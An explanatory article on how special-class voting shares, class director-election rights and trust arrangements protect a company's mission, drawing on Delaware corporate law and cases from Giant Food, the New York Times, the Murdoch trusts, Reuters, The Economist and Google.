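# Special-class voting shares and director-election rights as mission protection

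## How share classes divide votes and board seats

A special class of shares has rights under the company's founding document that its other shares lack, such as the right to elect certain directors or to block a merger. These rights need not be proportional to the money the holder has invested. Newspaper families and the founders of Google and Meta have used special voting shares to keep control of decisions that outside investors would otherwise make. Related arrangements have given power to an independent board at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, a foundation at the AI company OpenAI and a trust at its competitor Anthropic. The stated reason is often to protect a purpose that ordinary investors might abandon. A mission holder is the person or body that receives special rights to protect that purpose.

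Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, wherever they do business, so most of the rules below come from the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL).

### Shares, charters, boards and votes

In *Colon v. Bumble, Inc* (2023), Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes, explained that a share is a bundle of rights. Unless the company provides otherwise, the holder may vote, sell the share and sue. The holder also receives a portion of any dividend the directors declare, and of whatever remains after creditors are paid if the company winds up. A company can strengthen or weaken many of these rights, and can remove the vote entirely, but it cannot remove the right to inspect its books or sue over disloyalty.

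A company makes such changes in its charter, formally the certificate of incorporation, which it files with the state. Under section 102, in the Delaware Code's *Formation* subchapter, the charter must state the number of shares in each class and the special powers and limits of each. It may instead authorise the directors to fix those terms later, which lets them create a new class without further approval from the stockholders (the American word for shareholders). Bylaws rank below the charter and cover meetings, officers and similar matters.

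Section 141(a), in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, gives the job of running the company to a board of directors rather than to the stockholders. Directors need not own any shares. The board normally acts by a majority vote of the directors present, and a majority of all the directors must attend to form a quorum.

Under the Delaware Code's *Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* subchapter, stockholders elect directors every year, and the candidates with the most votes win. A holder with 51% of the votes can therefore fill every seat up for election, unless the charter adopts cumulative voting, which lets a minority concentrate its votes on one candidate. Mergers and most charter amendments need approval from both the board and the stockholders.

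### Separating votes from money

Under Delaware law, section 212(a) gives each share one vote by default. If a charter departs from that default, every reference in the statute to a majority of stock means a majority of votes. Section 151(a) lets a corporation issue classes of stock with full, limited or no voting powers and with other special rights.

The Delaware Supreme Court considered how far the separation can go in a dispute over Giant Food, a grocery company. Two families, the Cohens and the Lehrmans, each held a class of stock that elected two of the company's four directors. In 1949 the stockholders unanimously amended the charter to prevent deadlock by creating a third class, consisting of one share with a face value of $10. The share earned no dividends and had no claim on the company's assets beyond that $10, but its holder elected a fifth director.

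Jacob Lehrman later sued, arguing among other things that public policy forbade a share with a vote and no real ownership interest. Writing for the court in *Lehrman v. Cohen*, Herrmann (1966) rejected the argument. Section 151(a) plainly allowed shares with property rights and no vote, so Herrmann saw no reason to condemn shares with a vote and no property rights. It made no legal difference that the class had only one share or that the share cost $10. Herrmann also found that the other directors had not improperly given away their duties, because the stockholders had made the arrangement through the charter.

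Votes can also follow a formula. Section 151(a) allows them to depend on facts outside the charter, provided the charter explains how those facts operate. Laster collected earlier examples that had survived challenge:

- At Providence & Worcester, a holder had one vote per share for the first 50 shares and one vote for every 20 after that, up to a cap.
- The charter in *Williams v. Geier* gave ten votes to shares that a holder had kept for three years.
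- Magellan Petroleum gave each stockholder a single vote, however many shares that person owned.

### Supervoting shares

A dual-class company has two or more classes of common stock with different voting rights. A supervoting share carries more votes than an ordinary share, often ten to one, but usually has the same claim on profits.

Suppose one holder owns a fraction x of the equity, all of it in shares with k votes each, and everybody else owns one-vote shares. The holder has kx votes for every 1 − x votes the others have, so the holder's fraction of the total vote is kx / (kx + 1 − x). This exceeds one half when kx is greater than 1 − x, which means x is greater than 1/(k + 1).

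| Votes per special share (k) | Equity needed for a majority of votes | Votes held with 10% of the equity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | 10% |
| 5 | more than 16.7% | 35.7% |
| 10 | more than 9.1% | 52.6% |
| 20 | more than 4.8% | 69.0% |

These figures assume that everyone votes. Many small investors do not, so a holder can often win with less.

Whether supervoting shares keep a founder in control depends on what kind of shares the company sells later. Take a company with 100 shares, of which the founder owns 10 with ten votes each. The founder has 100 votes and the other shareholders have 90. If the company sells ten more ordinary shares, each side has 100 votes and the founder no longer has a majority. Selling an eleventh puts the founder in the minority. If the company sells non-voting shares instead, the founder keeps 52.6% of the votes however small the founder's stake becomes.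 Laster made the same point, that non-voting stock lets insiders keep control at any level of ownership.

Bumble, the dating-app company in Laster's case, has an unusual charter that reaches the ten-to-one result by giving ten votes per share to anyone who signed a particular stockholder agreement. Only the founder, Whitney Wolfe Herd, and the investment firm Blackstone held shares on those terms. Each also held one share of a second class, whose votes depended on the holder's stake in the underlying business. Herd's single share carried about 250 million votes and Blackstone's about 344 million. Together they had 92.2% of the voting power. Laster upheld the arrangement.

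### A class right to elect directors

Section 141(d) allows a charter to give any class the right to elect one or more directors. Only the holders of that class may elect those directors, and normally only they may remove them. The charter sets the length of these directors' terms and can give each of them more or less than one vote on the board.

The number of directors a share class elects does not depend on the size of its holder's stake. Starting in 1959, Giant Food sold 200,000 non-voting shares to the public for over $3 million, and the $10 share still elected one director in five. This would have been true even if the company had sold ordinary shares instead.

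A right to elect a fixed number of directors weakens as the board grows, because two seats out of five carry much more voting power than two out of fifteen. Under section 141(b), the bylaws control the number of directors unless the charter fixes it. A mission holder is therefore better protected if the charter fixes the number or if the holder can elect a stated proportion of the board.

### Veto rights

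A veto right lets its holder block a listed decision by withholding consent. Section 102(b)(4) of the DGCL allows a charter to create this right by requiring, for any corporate action, a larger vote than the statute does or a separate class vote. If a merger needs the special class's approval, the class can stop it by doing nothing. Section 242(b)(2) itself provides a narrow veto by giving a class its own vote on charter amendments that would adversely change its rights.

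Start-up investors routinely negotiate vetoes called "protective provisions". Built In's *Founders’ Cheatsheet* describes how the list tends to grow as a company raises more money, and how founders soften it. They can drop the class vote whenever the board has approved the action, or confine the veto to actions that would hurt the class's own shares. Either limit would badly weaken a mission holder, because a board that wants to abandon the mission will have approved the change, and the change may do the special shares no financial harm.

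Companies also grant vetoes by contract. In March 2025, MPower Financing, which lends to international students, signed an agreement with two investment funds that had lent it money, Tilden Park and King Street. The agreement, described in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), lets Tilden Park appoint four directors and King Street three. It also requires both funds' written consent before MPower issues stock, takes on debt, merges, changes its corporate documents or the size of its board, hires or fires managers, or starts a bankruptcy. King Street appoints too few directors to install a chief executive, but it can refuse every candidate that Tilden Park's directors propose.

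### Removing and replacing a class-elected director

A class's right to elect directors would be worth little if other stockholders could then remove them. Under section 141(k), holders of a majority of the shares entitled to vote for directors can generally remove a director with or without cause. If the board has staggered terms, they need cause unless the charter provides otherwise. When a class has elected a director, only that class can remove the director without cause.

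That protection covers only removal without cause. On the natural reading of section 141(k), the wider body of stockholders can still remove a class-elected director for cause, meaning serious misconduct or something close to it, but they must follow a fair procedure. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which stockholders signed a document removing an independent director, Piero Grandi, for cause, without notice or a chance to contest the charges. The court held the removal ineffective. It also threw out another director's election because it lacked the required consent of a majority of the preferred class.

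Directors cannot remove a fellow director. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* cites *Kurtz v. Holbrook* (2010) for this rule. In that case, the Court of Chancery also struck down a proposed bylaw that would have shrunk the board. The court can remove a director under section 225(c), but only after a felony conviction connected with the director's duties or a judgment of disloyalty. It must also find that the director did not act in good faith and that removal is necessary to avoid irreparable harm.

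When a class seat falls vacant, section 223(a)(2) allows the remaining directors elected by that class to fill it. A class with only one seat has no remaining director, so its holders must elect the replacement. This rule is a default that the charter or the bylaws can change, so a mission holder has good reason to want it written into the charter.

### Two majorities on a seven-seat board

In a company with seven directors, a family might own supervoting shares with 52.6% of the general vote, while a trust owns one special share that elects four directors. The other voting stockholders, including the family, elect the remaining three.

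The family fills those three seats and wins any ordinary stockholder vote. The trust's four directors can choose the chief executive, set the budget and decide strategy. They make a quorum by themselves, while the family's three directors need at least one trust director present. Neither side can remove the other's directors without cause. A merger needs approval from both the board and the stockholders, so either side can block it.

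The board majority therefore gives more day-to-day control. It also helps the trust when seats fall vacant. If one of the family's directors dies, section 223(a)(1) by default lets a majority of all the directors in office choose the replacement, and the trust's four directors are a majority. But the replacement holds a general seat, so the family can use its majority of the general vote to remove that director without cause. Unless the charter forbids it, the family can do this by written consent, without waiting for a meeting.

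The DGCL recognises both kinds of power. Section 144 governs deals in which a controlling stockholder, one with enough power that the law may impose duties on it, has a conflict of interest. The definition covers anyone who has most of the votes in general director elections, has most of the votes in electing the directors who hold most of the board's votes, or has a contractual right to choose a board majority. Under this definition, the family and the trust could both be controlling stockholders of the same company.

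### Fiduciary duty and the public benefit corporation

Directors can pursue the mission only within their fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act with care and loyalty, which controlling stockholders sometimes owe too. In an ordinary Delaware company, as Cook summarised the law, directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for its stockholders. They may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to that end. Courts usually defer to directors' business decisions, but they examine sales of control more closely and conflicts of interest most closely. A charter can spare directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for disloyalty. Separate case law covers whether a director elected by one class of shares may favour that class.

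In Delaware, a public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in the charter. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter sets out this duty and treats a balancing decision as proper if it is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Delaware introduced the form in 2013, and *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a commentary by the law firm Weil, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that have listed their shares or plan to.

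PBC status allows directors to protect a mission but does much less to make them do so. The intended beneficiaries cannot sue. Under section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty. If the company is listed, the threshold is $2 million worth of shares when that is less than 2%. A trust with a single $10 share would normally fall far short of either threshold, so it has to rely on its power to choose directors.

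The MPower case shows how much discretion PBC directors have. The two funds' rescue financing was to raise their combined holding from about 25% to nearly 85%, and other stockholders sued the committee of directors that had approved it. Cook held that PBC directors have no duty to obtain the best price when control changes hands, and dismissed the suit because the committee's decision fell within the statutory protection. That freedom would help a board turn down a rich buyer who threatened the mission, but in MPower it protected a deal that gave control of the company to its lenders.

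### A person's judgement or a purpose

People defend special shares with two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that a particular founder or family has good judgement and should be able to use it without interference. The other is that the company's purpose should last regardless of who is in charge.

Bumble's charter ties Herd's ten-to-one votes to her personally. She loses them when she ceases to be either an employee or a director. The extra votes of Herd and the other holder end seven years after the company lists on the stock market, or earlier if their combined stake falls below 7.5%. None of these terms refers to Bumble's mission.

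Giant Food told investors in its prospectuses that the $10 share existed only to break deadlocks. Its holder, the company's lawyer Joseph Danzansky, used it to become the fifth director, and for fourteen years he had no deadlock to break. In October 1964, the stockholders approved a fifteen-year contract to employ Danzansky at $67,600 a year. The Cohens and Danzansky voted their shares in favour, and the Lehrmans voted against. The board made Danzansky president the same day, by three votes to two. Herrmann ruled only that the share was valid. Jacob Lehrman's separate claim that these events broke the original bargain was not part of the appeal.

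The charter gave the holder a full vote for a director and did not mention deadlocks. Under today's section 141(d), the drafters could probably have given the fifth director a vote only when the other four were tied. Editorial independence and the public good are much harder to define in a voting rule than a tie is, so a charter meant to protect them usually has to give somebody a vote and rely on that person, or on an outside document that binds them, for the vote to be used as intended.

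## Newspaper families, Reuters and The Economist

People who want to keep a newspaper independent have often used its share structure to do so. At The New York Times Company, a family trust can elect most of the directors. The news agency Reuters and the magazine The Economist rely more on independent trustees, who can block a change of control but do not run the business.

### How a family elects most of the New York Times board

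Adolph Ochs bought The New York Times in 1896, and his family has controlled it ever since. The company has two classes of stock. Class A trades on the stock exchange, and the family holds nearly all of Class B. According to The New York Times Company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), the charter lets Class A elect 30% of the board, rounded up to a whole number of seats, and Class B elect the rest. Class A therefore elects four of the current 13 directors, and Class B elects nine (Quartr, *The New York Times Company (NYT) Proxy Filing summary*, 2026).

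The New York Times Company's *2025 Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2026) lists 160,457,961 Class A shares and 780,724 Class B shares as of February 2026, so Class B is less than half of 1% of the total. Anyone with a bare majority of Class B, or about 0.24% of all the company's shares, could elect nine of the 13 directors.

The family's power comes from its separate right to elect directors, which the charter sets as a proportion of the board rather than a fixed number of seats. Class B shares are not supervoting shares, and they have almost no influence when the two classes vote together, as they do on the choice of auditor.

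### The trust that holds the Class B shares

The Ochs-Sulzberger Trust owns 94.6% of the Class B shares. Its stated purpose, taken from Ochs's will, is to keep the Times independent, "entirely fearless, free of ulterior influence and unselfishly devoted to the public welfare". Unless the trustees decide that a sale would serve this purpose better, they must keep the shares and vote them against any merger or sale that would end their control of the newspaper.

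The trust has eight trustees. In general, the trustees appoint four, and the family beneficiaries elect the other four. Every action, including removing a trustee, needs six votes, so any three trustees can block a sale and the other five cannot remove them. The trustees can amend some of the trust's terms, but not the terms on keeping, selling or converting the Class B shares.

The six-vote rule could also cause trouble in ordinary years. If three trustees refused to agree on how to vote for directors, the trust could not cast its votes. If the trust then stayed away from the meeting, Class B would have no quorum.

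In 1986, family members and the company signed a separate agreement that removes most of the financial reward for selling control. A family member who wants to sell Class B shares must first offer them to the rest of the family, and then to the company, at the market price of Class A. If neither buys them, the shares convert to Class A before an outsider receives them. A dissatisfied family member therefore can't sell the Class B votes to an outsider or charge extra for them. In a merger, the signatories must convert their Class B shares first, so that they receive the same price as everybody else.

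The family would still profit from a high bid, like any other shareholder. The trust and another family entity own 3.5% of Class A, and more than 80 relatives have their own holdings. But the agreement prevents the family from receiving a larger premium than public shareholders.

Neither arrangement is permanent. The trust ends 21 years after the death of the last survivor among the descendants of Ochs's daughter, Iphigene Ochs Sulzberger, who were alive on December 14, 2000. If one of them was a newborn who lives to 90, the trust will last until about 2111. The 1986 agreement uses the same formula with a date in August 1986, so it could expire earlier. When the trust ends, its shares will go to the descendants then living.

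That has happened once already, when Ochs's earlier trust ended automatically on his daughter's death in February 1990 and control passed to her four children. In 1997 they chose to put the shares into the present trust. Their 1986 agreement already restricted sales, but the new trust and its statement of purpose depended on all four heirs agreeing.

The trust protects the newspaper from outside buyers much better than it protects the newsroom from the family. A.G. Sulzberger is a trustee, the publisher of the Times and the chairman of the company's board. If the family's interests conflicted with the paper's, the people who had to notice would mostly be family members or people they had chosen. The trustees also decide whether a sale serves the trust's purpose.

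### The Murdochs and the inheritance of votes

Rupert Murdoch's family shows what can happen when heirs disagree. The Murdoch Family Trust held roughly 40% of the voting shares in Fox Corp., which owns Fox News, and in News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal. According to Capital Brief, Murdoch's divorce settlement with his second wife, Anna Mann, required the trust to give equal control to his four oldest children, Prudence, Elisabeth, Lachlan and James.

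Because the four children had equal votes, three of them could overrule the fourth after their father's death. Murdoch wanted Lachlan to succeed him and went to court to change the trust so that Lachlan alone would have control (Fortune, 2025). The trust was supposed to be irrevocable, and the other three children opposed the change. The case ran in Nevada until the family settled in September 2025.

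News Corp (2025) announced that Prudence, Elisabeth and James would no longer be beneficiaries of any trust holding shares in the companies. Each received about $1.1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Murdoch’s $3.3 Billion Succession Deal Hands Lachlan Control* (2025). Axios' *Murdoch family resolves messy succession battle with new family trust* (2025) reports that the deal also bars them from buying shares in either company again. The new trust lasts until 2050, and Lachlan alone controls its votes. His half-sisters Grace and Chloe share equally in the money but "have no say" (Michigan Public, 2025).

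The old trust sold about 31 million Class B voting shares to help pay the three departing children. That left a family company with about 36% of the voting shares at Fox and 33% at News Corp. Lachlan therefore lacks a majority at either company, though a single block of that size is hard to outvote when the remaining shares are scattered among many investors.

Bloomberg concluded that the settlement ensures that Fox News and the rest of the group keep their conservative slant. If so, control of the trust's votes was worth $3.3 billion to the winning side partly because it included control of the editorial line. Public shareholders in Fox and News Corp had no say in which child would set that line.

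The Murdoch trust and the Ochs-Sulzberger Trust both kept large blocks of votes in family hands, but they handled disagreement differently. At the New York Times, six of the eight trustees must approve a change of control, and they must test it against a written purpose. The Murdochs' dispute was about which children would hold the votes, and it ended with one person in charge and the others paid to leave. A structure like the Murdochs' can keep outsiders from changing a newspaper's politics while leaving the controlling heir free to change them.

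### How one Reuters share can outvote a buyer

Reuters adopted its Trust Principles in 1941, in agreement with the two British newspaper associations that then owned it. The first of the five principles is that Reuters must never "pass into the hands of any one interest, group, or faction". Others require integrity, freedom from bias and reliable news, and the fifth commits the business to expanding to keep its leading position.

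A stock market listing made the first principle hard to guarantee, because anyone can buy listed shares. When Reuters went public in 1984, its directors and shareholders set up a separate company to hold a single Founders Share, according to Thomson Reuters' *The Trust Principles*. That company's directors, called trustees, must ensure as far as possible that the business follows the principles.

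In normal times the Founders Share has no say in electing the board. Its general voting power begins when an outsider builds up a large stake. (The AI company Anthropic has a trust whose single share works all the time, electing a majority of the board, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.)

The articles Thomson Reuters drew up for the 2008 merger, since amended, set out the trustees' voting power in two stages. The first begins when someone the trustees have not approved acquires 15% of the voting shares. The trustees may then vote on every resolution, casting one hundred times as many votes as all shareholders other than the buyer cast, in the same proportions.

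Suppose a buyer owns 40 million of a company's 100 million shares and votes for a resolution. The other shareholders cast 25 million votes in favour and 35 million against. The resolution would ordinarily pass by 65 million to 35 million. If the trustees use the Founders Share, they add 2,500 million votes in favour and 3,500 million against, and the resolution fails by 3,535 million to 2,565 million.

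The buyer's 40 million votes can now change the result only if the other shareholders are almost evenly divided. If F of their votes are for the resolution and G are against, and the buyer casts A votes for it, it passes only when

A > 101 × (G − F).

With 40 million votes, the buyer can overcome an opposing margin of just under 400,000. At this stage, the trustees choose only whether to use the share. If they use it, the other shareholders decide the outcome.

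The second stage gives the trustees more discretion. It applies if they reasonably believe that an unapproved person has acquired, or is trying to acquire, 30% of the voting shares, and conclude that the first power is not enough to uphold the principles. One trustee can start it by signing a notice to the company. The number of votes then depends on how much of the company belongs to "approved persons", the shareholders the trustees have accepted.

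| Share of votes held by approved persons | Votes the trustees may cast on most resolutions |
|---|---|
| 35% or less | Enough to pass or defeat the resolution |
| More than 35%, but less than the majority needed | One more than the buyer has, or enough to complete a majority with the approved persons, whichever is greater |
| At least the majority needed | None, if the approved persons vote as they promised |

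For example, if an approved family held 40% and a hostile buyer held 32%, the trustees would receive 32% plus one vote. The trustees and the family could together outvote the buyer even if every other shareholder sided with the buyer.

The articles also include rules to prevent evasion. The company can demand that shareholders declare who really owns their shares, and anyone who fails to answer within 14 days counts as a hostile buyer. Under the current rules, a shareholder meeting has no quorum for any business if the trustees are entitled to vote on a resolution there but don't attend. Nobody can change the rights of the Founders Share without the trustees' written consent.

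The Reuters trustees have used the threat at least once. Uffe Ellemann-Jensen, a former Danish foreign minister who became their chairman in 2013, described the episode in The Baron's *Principles and power*, an interview by a former Reuters correspondent. Around the time of the flotation, Rupert Murdoch, then a non-executive director of Reuters, built up a stake of more than 15%. The trustees told him to sell the excess and said they would sell it themselves if he refused. He sold. In this account, the Founders Share worked without anyone having to cast a vote. But the account is secondhand, since Ellemann-Jensen became a trustee only in 2001 and heard the story from his predecessor, Pehr Gyllenhammar, and it comes from an institution with an interest in remembering the episode favourably.

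### Why the trustees accepted Thomson

In 2008, the Canadian company Thomson bought Reuters for $17 billion. Thomson belonged largely to one family, which holds its shares through a company called Woodbridge. On a plain reading, the first Trust Principle forbade the purchase, but the trustees agreed to it even though they had the power to resist.

Ellemann-Jensen based his explanation on the fifth principle. He said Reuters no longer had the resources to keep its leading position in news. He recalled that French Impressionist paintings hung on the boardroom floor of the Fleet Street headquarters at his first meeting as a trustee. The paintings were gone by his second meeting, and the building by his third. He said Reuters would have continued "down the drain" if the trustees had refused Thomson.

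In return, Thomson extended the Trust Principles to the whole combined business, which had about 60,000 employees, and recreated the Founders Share in the new company. The trustees had met people from the Thomson side and judged that they believed in the principles.

The interviewer suggested that the merger showed the trustees were powerless against a deal that both buyer and seller wanted. Ellemann-Jensen conceded that he had a point but maintained that the trustees could have said no. He had faced a harder question from a young journalist in Beijing, who asked how anybody could be sure the trustees would not break the first principle again if they had broken it once.

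I think the better criticism is of the principles rather than of the trustees' nerve.

The first and fifth can conflict, and their wording doesn't rank one above the other. A body that must defend both independence and commercial leadership can always argue for selling to a rich owner when the business is weak, which is also when buyers are most likely to appear.

The merger changed what the Founders Share can do. Woodbridge has promised to vote in support of the Trust Principles, and in return the trustees have irrevocably made it an approved person for as long as the Thomson family controls it. In April 2026 Woodbridge owned about 71% of the common shares, according to Thomson Reuters' *Management Proxy Circular and Notice of Annual Meeting of Shareholders* (2026). Each share carries one vote, so Woodbridge can elect the whole board. No outsider can reach 30% unless Woodbridge sells. The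 trustees' extra votes were never designed to stop Woodbridge.

The trustees' most useful power today is probably their veto. Thomson Reuters (2026) states in its annual report that it cannot sell Reuters to an unrelated buyer, or make material acquisitions or disposals involving Reuters, without the trustees' written consent. An agreement from December 2020 also addresses the shortage of money that worried the trustees in 2008. Reuters must reinvest all the licence fees from its news contract with the London Stock Exchange Group in the Reuters business, and it needs the trustees' consent to any contract change that would reduce the annual fee.

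The selection process gives the trustees some independence from the owner. A nomination committee proposes candidates, and two of its members are appointed after consultation with the European Court of Human Rights. Trustees serve three-year terms, up to nine years in total. They meet at least twice a year and have a right to be consulted on the choice of Reuters' editor-in-chief.

The trustees cannot supervise daily journalism, as Ellemann-Jensen acknowledged. He said the words "to the extent possible" in their duty were there to protect them, since they could not inspect every part of a company that size. They had debated for years whether Breakingviews, the company's opinion service, was compatible with freedom from bias, without reaching a conclusion.

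### The Economist's limits on its own shareholders

The Economist goes further than Reuters in separating ownership from votes. Exor, the investment company of Italy's Agnelli family, owns 43.4% of the group, but no shareholder, or group of shareholders acting together, may cast more than 20% of the votes (The Irish Times, *Canadian billionaire Stephen Smith buys 27% stake in The Economist*, 2026). The articles of association also forbid anyone to own more than half the shares.

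Exor's share of the equity is more than twice the largest share of the vote it could hold, which is the reverse of how a supervoting share works. Holders of special "A" and "B" shares have a say in appointing directors, and Exor owns all of the B shares. Trustees hold another set of shares, and the company needs their consent for certain corporate decisions, including a sale of a large stake.

The arrangement has now been through two big changes of ownership. The education publisher Pearson had held a non-controlling half of the company since 1928. In 2015 it sold three-fifths of that holding to Exor, and the group bought back the rest. The group paid £182 million for those shares, according to Axios' *Rothschild family sells 27% stake in The Economist to Canadian billionaire* (2026). The Economist told its readers at the time of the sale that four independent trustees "fiercely guarded"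 its editorial independence.

The second change began in 2025, when Lynn Forester de Rothschild decided to sell her family's 26.9% stake. *Storied, faceless, and stubbornly profitable* (Tani, 2026) cites a person familiar with the process who said she had argued for higher profit margins and larger dividends and had failed to get them. The group made an operating profit of £48.1 million on revenue of £368.5 million in 2025, a margin of about 13%, but she could not make it pay out more, even with over a quarter of the company.

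The need for the trustees' consent also influenced who might replace her. Tani reported that the German publisher Axel Springer and other media companies looked at the stake and came to believe that the family and the paper wanted a passive buyer who would satisfy the trustees. The buyer was Stephen Smith, a Canadian financier with no previous large investment in media, who promised to support the paper's editorial independence. The deal closed on April 23, 2026, according to Slaughter and May (2026), the law firm that advised him.

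Smith's promise matters less than the group's voting rules. He and Exor together own about 70% of the group, but if they acted together they could cast only 20% of the votes. A veto over buyers can still lower the price a seller gets, because it excludes people who would pay for influence. The parties did not disclose the price, so there is no way to tell how much the seller lost here.

The sale still affected the newsroom despite the rules. After the announcement, the board asked the editor, Zanny Minton Beddoes, to stay for two more years, beyond the paper's informal ten-year limit. The foreign editor, Patrick Foulis, whom many had seen as her successor, then left. Minton Beddoes had planned to give the trustees, who do not own the business for profit, a list of several candidates, so the next editor will still have to come before them.

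### Whether family control improves journalism

These histories are good evidence of who kept control but much weaker evidence of the quality of the journalism. The Times has had the same controlling family for 130 years, but its success could owe as much to its market, its editors or its size. Long-lived family papers are also a selected group, which excludes papers whose families sold or went bankrupt. A fair test would compare similar newspapers before and after a change of ownership, using measures such as the number of reporters, corrections, investigations and favourable stories about the owner.

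Defenders of family control reasonably argue that an owner whom other shareholders cannot remove can publish a story that loses the company advertising, or keep paying for foreign reporting through a bad year. The same protection also lets the owner drop the story or cut the reporting. Special votes make a newspaper independent of the stock market, and a family can use that independence to protect its politics or its income as well as its reporters.

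How far a family can do so depends on the terms. At the Times, the 1986 agreement makes it hard to profit from the votes, so the suspicion that the family is holding out for a better price for control has little force. The suspicion about politics is harder to answer, because the family appoints or elects the publisher's fellow trustees. At Fox and News Corp, the settlement valued the right to decide at a very large sum and gave that right to the child whose views were closest to the existing editorial line.

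Independent trustees reduce both problems, since they don't inherit the votes and cannot sell them for personal gain. But Reuters' trustees meet a few times a year and depend heavily on what managers tell them, and when the business ran short of money they let a family take control. The Economist's trustees have had an easier task because their company has been profitable. A paper protected from its owners can still face pressure from customers. Tani reported that Minton Beddoes had worried in meetings about losing Republican readers in America if The Economist seemed too liberal or too hostile to Donald Trump.

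## Founder control at Google and Meta

When Google went public in 2004, its founders cited newspapers as the precedent for keeping control. Larry Page wrote in Google's *Founders' IPO Letter* that ordinary public ownership could endanger the independence and objectivity behind the search engine's success. He and co-founder Sergey Brin therefore set up two classes of stock. New investors bought Class A shares with one vote each, while the founders and many early shareholders kept Class B shares with ten.

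### The case Page made in 2004

Page argued mainly that Google should be managed for the long term. He thought stock markets push managers to give up large, uncertain gains for small, predictable ones. Google would instead fund projects such as one with a 10% chance of earning a billion dollars. Such a project is worth about $100 million on average, but nine times out of ten it earns nothing, so a manager whom shareholders can dismiss after a bad year has good reason to turn it down. Page also said Google would plan three to five years ahead and refuse to forecast its quarterly earnings.

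He also worried about takeovers, since both media and technology companies had faced hostile bids. Finally, he wrote that society needs free and unbiased information, so Google had "a responsibility to the world", and the ten-vote shares would help ensure that it met that responsibility.

The last argument is much weaker than the other two. Extra votes make it harder for outsiders to dismiss managers or buy the company, but they help the public only as long as the people who hold them want to help it.

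Page told investors in Google that they would have "little ability to influence its strategic decisions through their voting rights", and he called their purchase a risky bet on the team, especially himself and Brin. He also acknowledged that studies disagreed about whether dual-class companies had lower share prices.

Larry Page named The New York Times Company, The Washington Post Company and Dow Jones as models for Google's share structure. But at the Times, a trust with a written purpose holds most of the special shares. Google's founders copied the unequal votes and created nothing similar to the trust.

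### How the founders came to hold a majority

Page, Brin and Eric Schmidt, then the chief executive, had only 37.6% of the votes after the 2004 offering. Page told investors to expect the founders' share of the votes to grow, because a Class B share becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it. Each Class B share sold by another early investor therefore removes nine votes from the total.

Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founders own ten shares with ten votes each, other early investors also own ten shares with ten votes each, and the public owns 80 with one vote each. The founders have 100 of the 280 votes, or 35.7%. If the early investors sell all their shares to the public, and those shares convert to one vote each, the founders have 100 of 190 votes, or 52.6%, without buying any shares.

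As of April 2026, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes in Alphabet, Google's parent company since 2015 (Alphabet, 2026). Their combined 52.7% of the votes comes from owning 11.2% of the voting shares.

Brin and Page's share of the whole company is harder to work out, because Alphabet also has non-voting Class C shares. According to Alphabet's *Director's Dealing 2026* (2026), Brin held about 360 million of them in February 2026, which brings his stake to about 5.9% of all the stock. If Page also owns about as many Class C shares as Class B shares, they own roughly 12% together.

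Neither Google founder has a majority of the votes alone. If the two disagreed, the other shareholders would decide the outcome, which outside shareholders cannot do at Meta.

### How non-voting shares keep the majority safe

Google paid employees partly in stock and sometimes bought companies with it, and every new Class A share diluted the founders' votes. By 2012 the founders could see that they might eventually lose control this way. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, published that April, they proposed a third class of stock with no voting rights.

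Every shareholder would receive one new Class C share for each share they already owned. Like a two-for-one stock split, this would not immediately change anyone's percentage of the profits or the votes. Google could then use Class C shares to pay employees and the owners of companies it bought, which would dilute the founders' share of the profits but not their share of the votes.

The founders could also sell the new shares without losing votes. For example, a founder might own ten Class B shares in a company with 100 shares in total and hold 52.6% of the votes. He would receive ten Class C shares and could sell them all, halving his economic stake but keeping 52.6% of the votes.

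To prevent this, Page, Brin and Schmidt signed a "stapling" agreement. Anyone bound by it who sells a Class C share must also sell a Class B share or convert one into Class A. In the example, a founder who sold five Class C shares and converted five Class B shares would fall to 37.9% of the votes. The restriction on Page and Brin ends if their combined ownership falls below a set threshold. In February 2026, Brin gave away 437,500 Class A shares and the same number of Class C shares, which is consistent with the agreement.

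The agreement did not restrict Google's own use of Class C shares, which now make up 45% of Alphabet's shares. If each Class C share had one vote, the founders would have about 42% of all votes, again assuming that Page's holdings resemble Brin's.

Issuing new stock now barely threatens the founders' control, as a large share sale in June 2026 shows. According to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026), the company sold equal numbers of Class A and Class C shares to the public for $18 billion. It sold another $10 billion of the two classes to Berkshire Hathaway, whose dual-class structure Page had praised in 2004. By my calculation, the two sales together reduced the founders' share of the votes from 52.7% to 52.6%.

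Before that sale, Alphabet could have issued about 780 million more Class A shares, worth some $275 billion at the June price, without ending Page and Brin's voting majority. Employee stock cost the company about $25 billion in 2025. At that rate, and ignoring share buybacks, paying staff in Class A shares would have taken 11 years to end the majority. The founders were therefore right in 2012 that the change would matter only over the very long term.

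### The fight over Class C

The proposal needed a majority of all votes, with the classes voting together. David Drummond, Google's chief legal officer, told shareholders he expected it to pass because Page, Brin and Schmidt supported it and held a majority of the votes. A committee of independent directors had spent 15 months studying the idea with its own advisers, but outside shareholders had no separate vote.

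In *Are tech entrepreneurs as good as they think?*, a newspaper column from that week, Foley accused the founders of making their voting majority permanent while owning less than 17% of the company. The founders had argued in their letter announcing the plan that investors had known since 2004 that they were betting on the founders, and that the bet had paid off.

Foley had the better argument. The 2004 investors had accepted founder control that would gradually weaken as Google issued new stock, and Page and Brin wrote in 2012 that dilution would probably undermine it. They then used their votes to remove that limit, though they conceded that there was no particular urgency.

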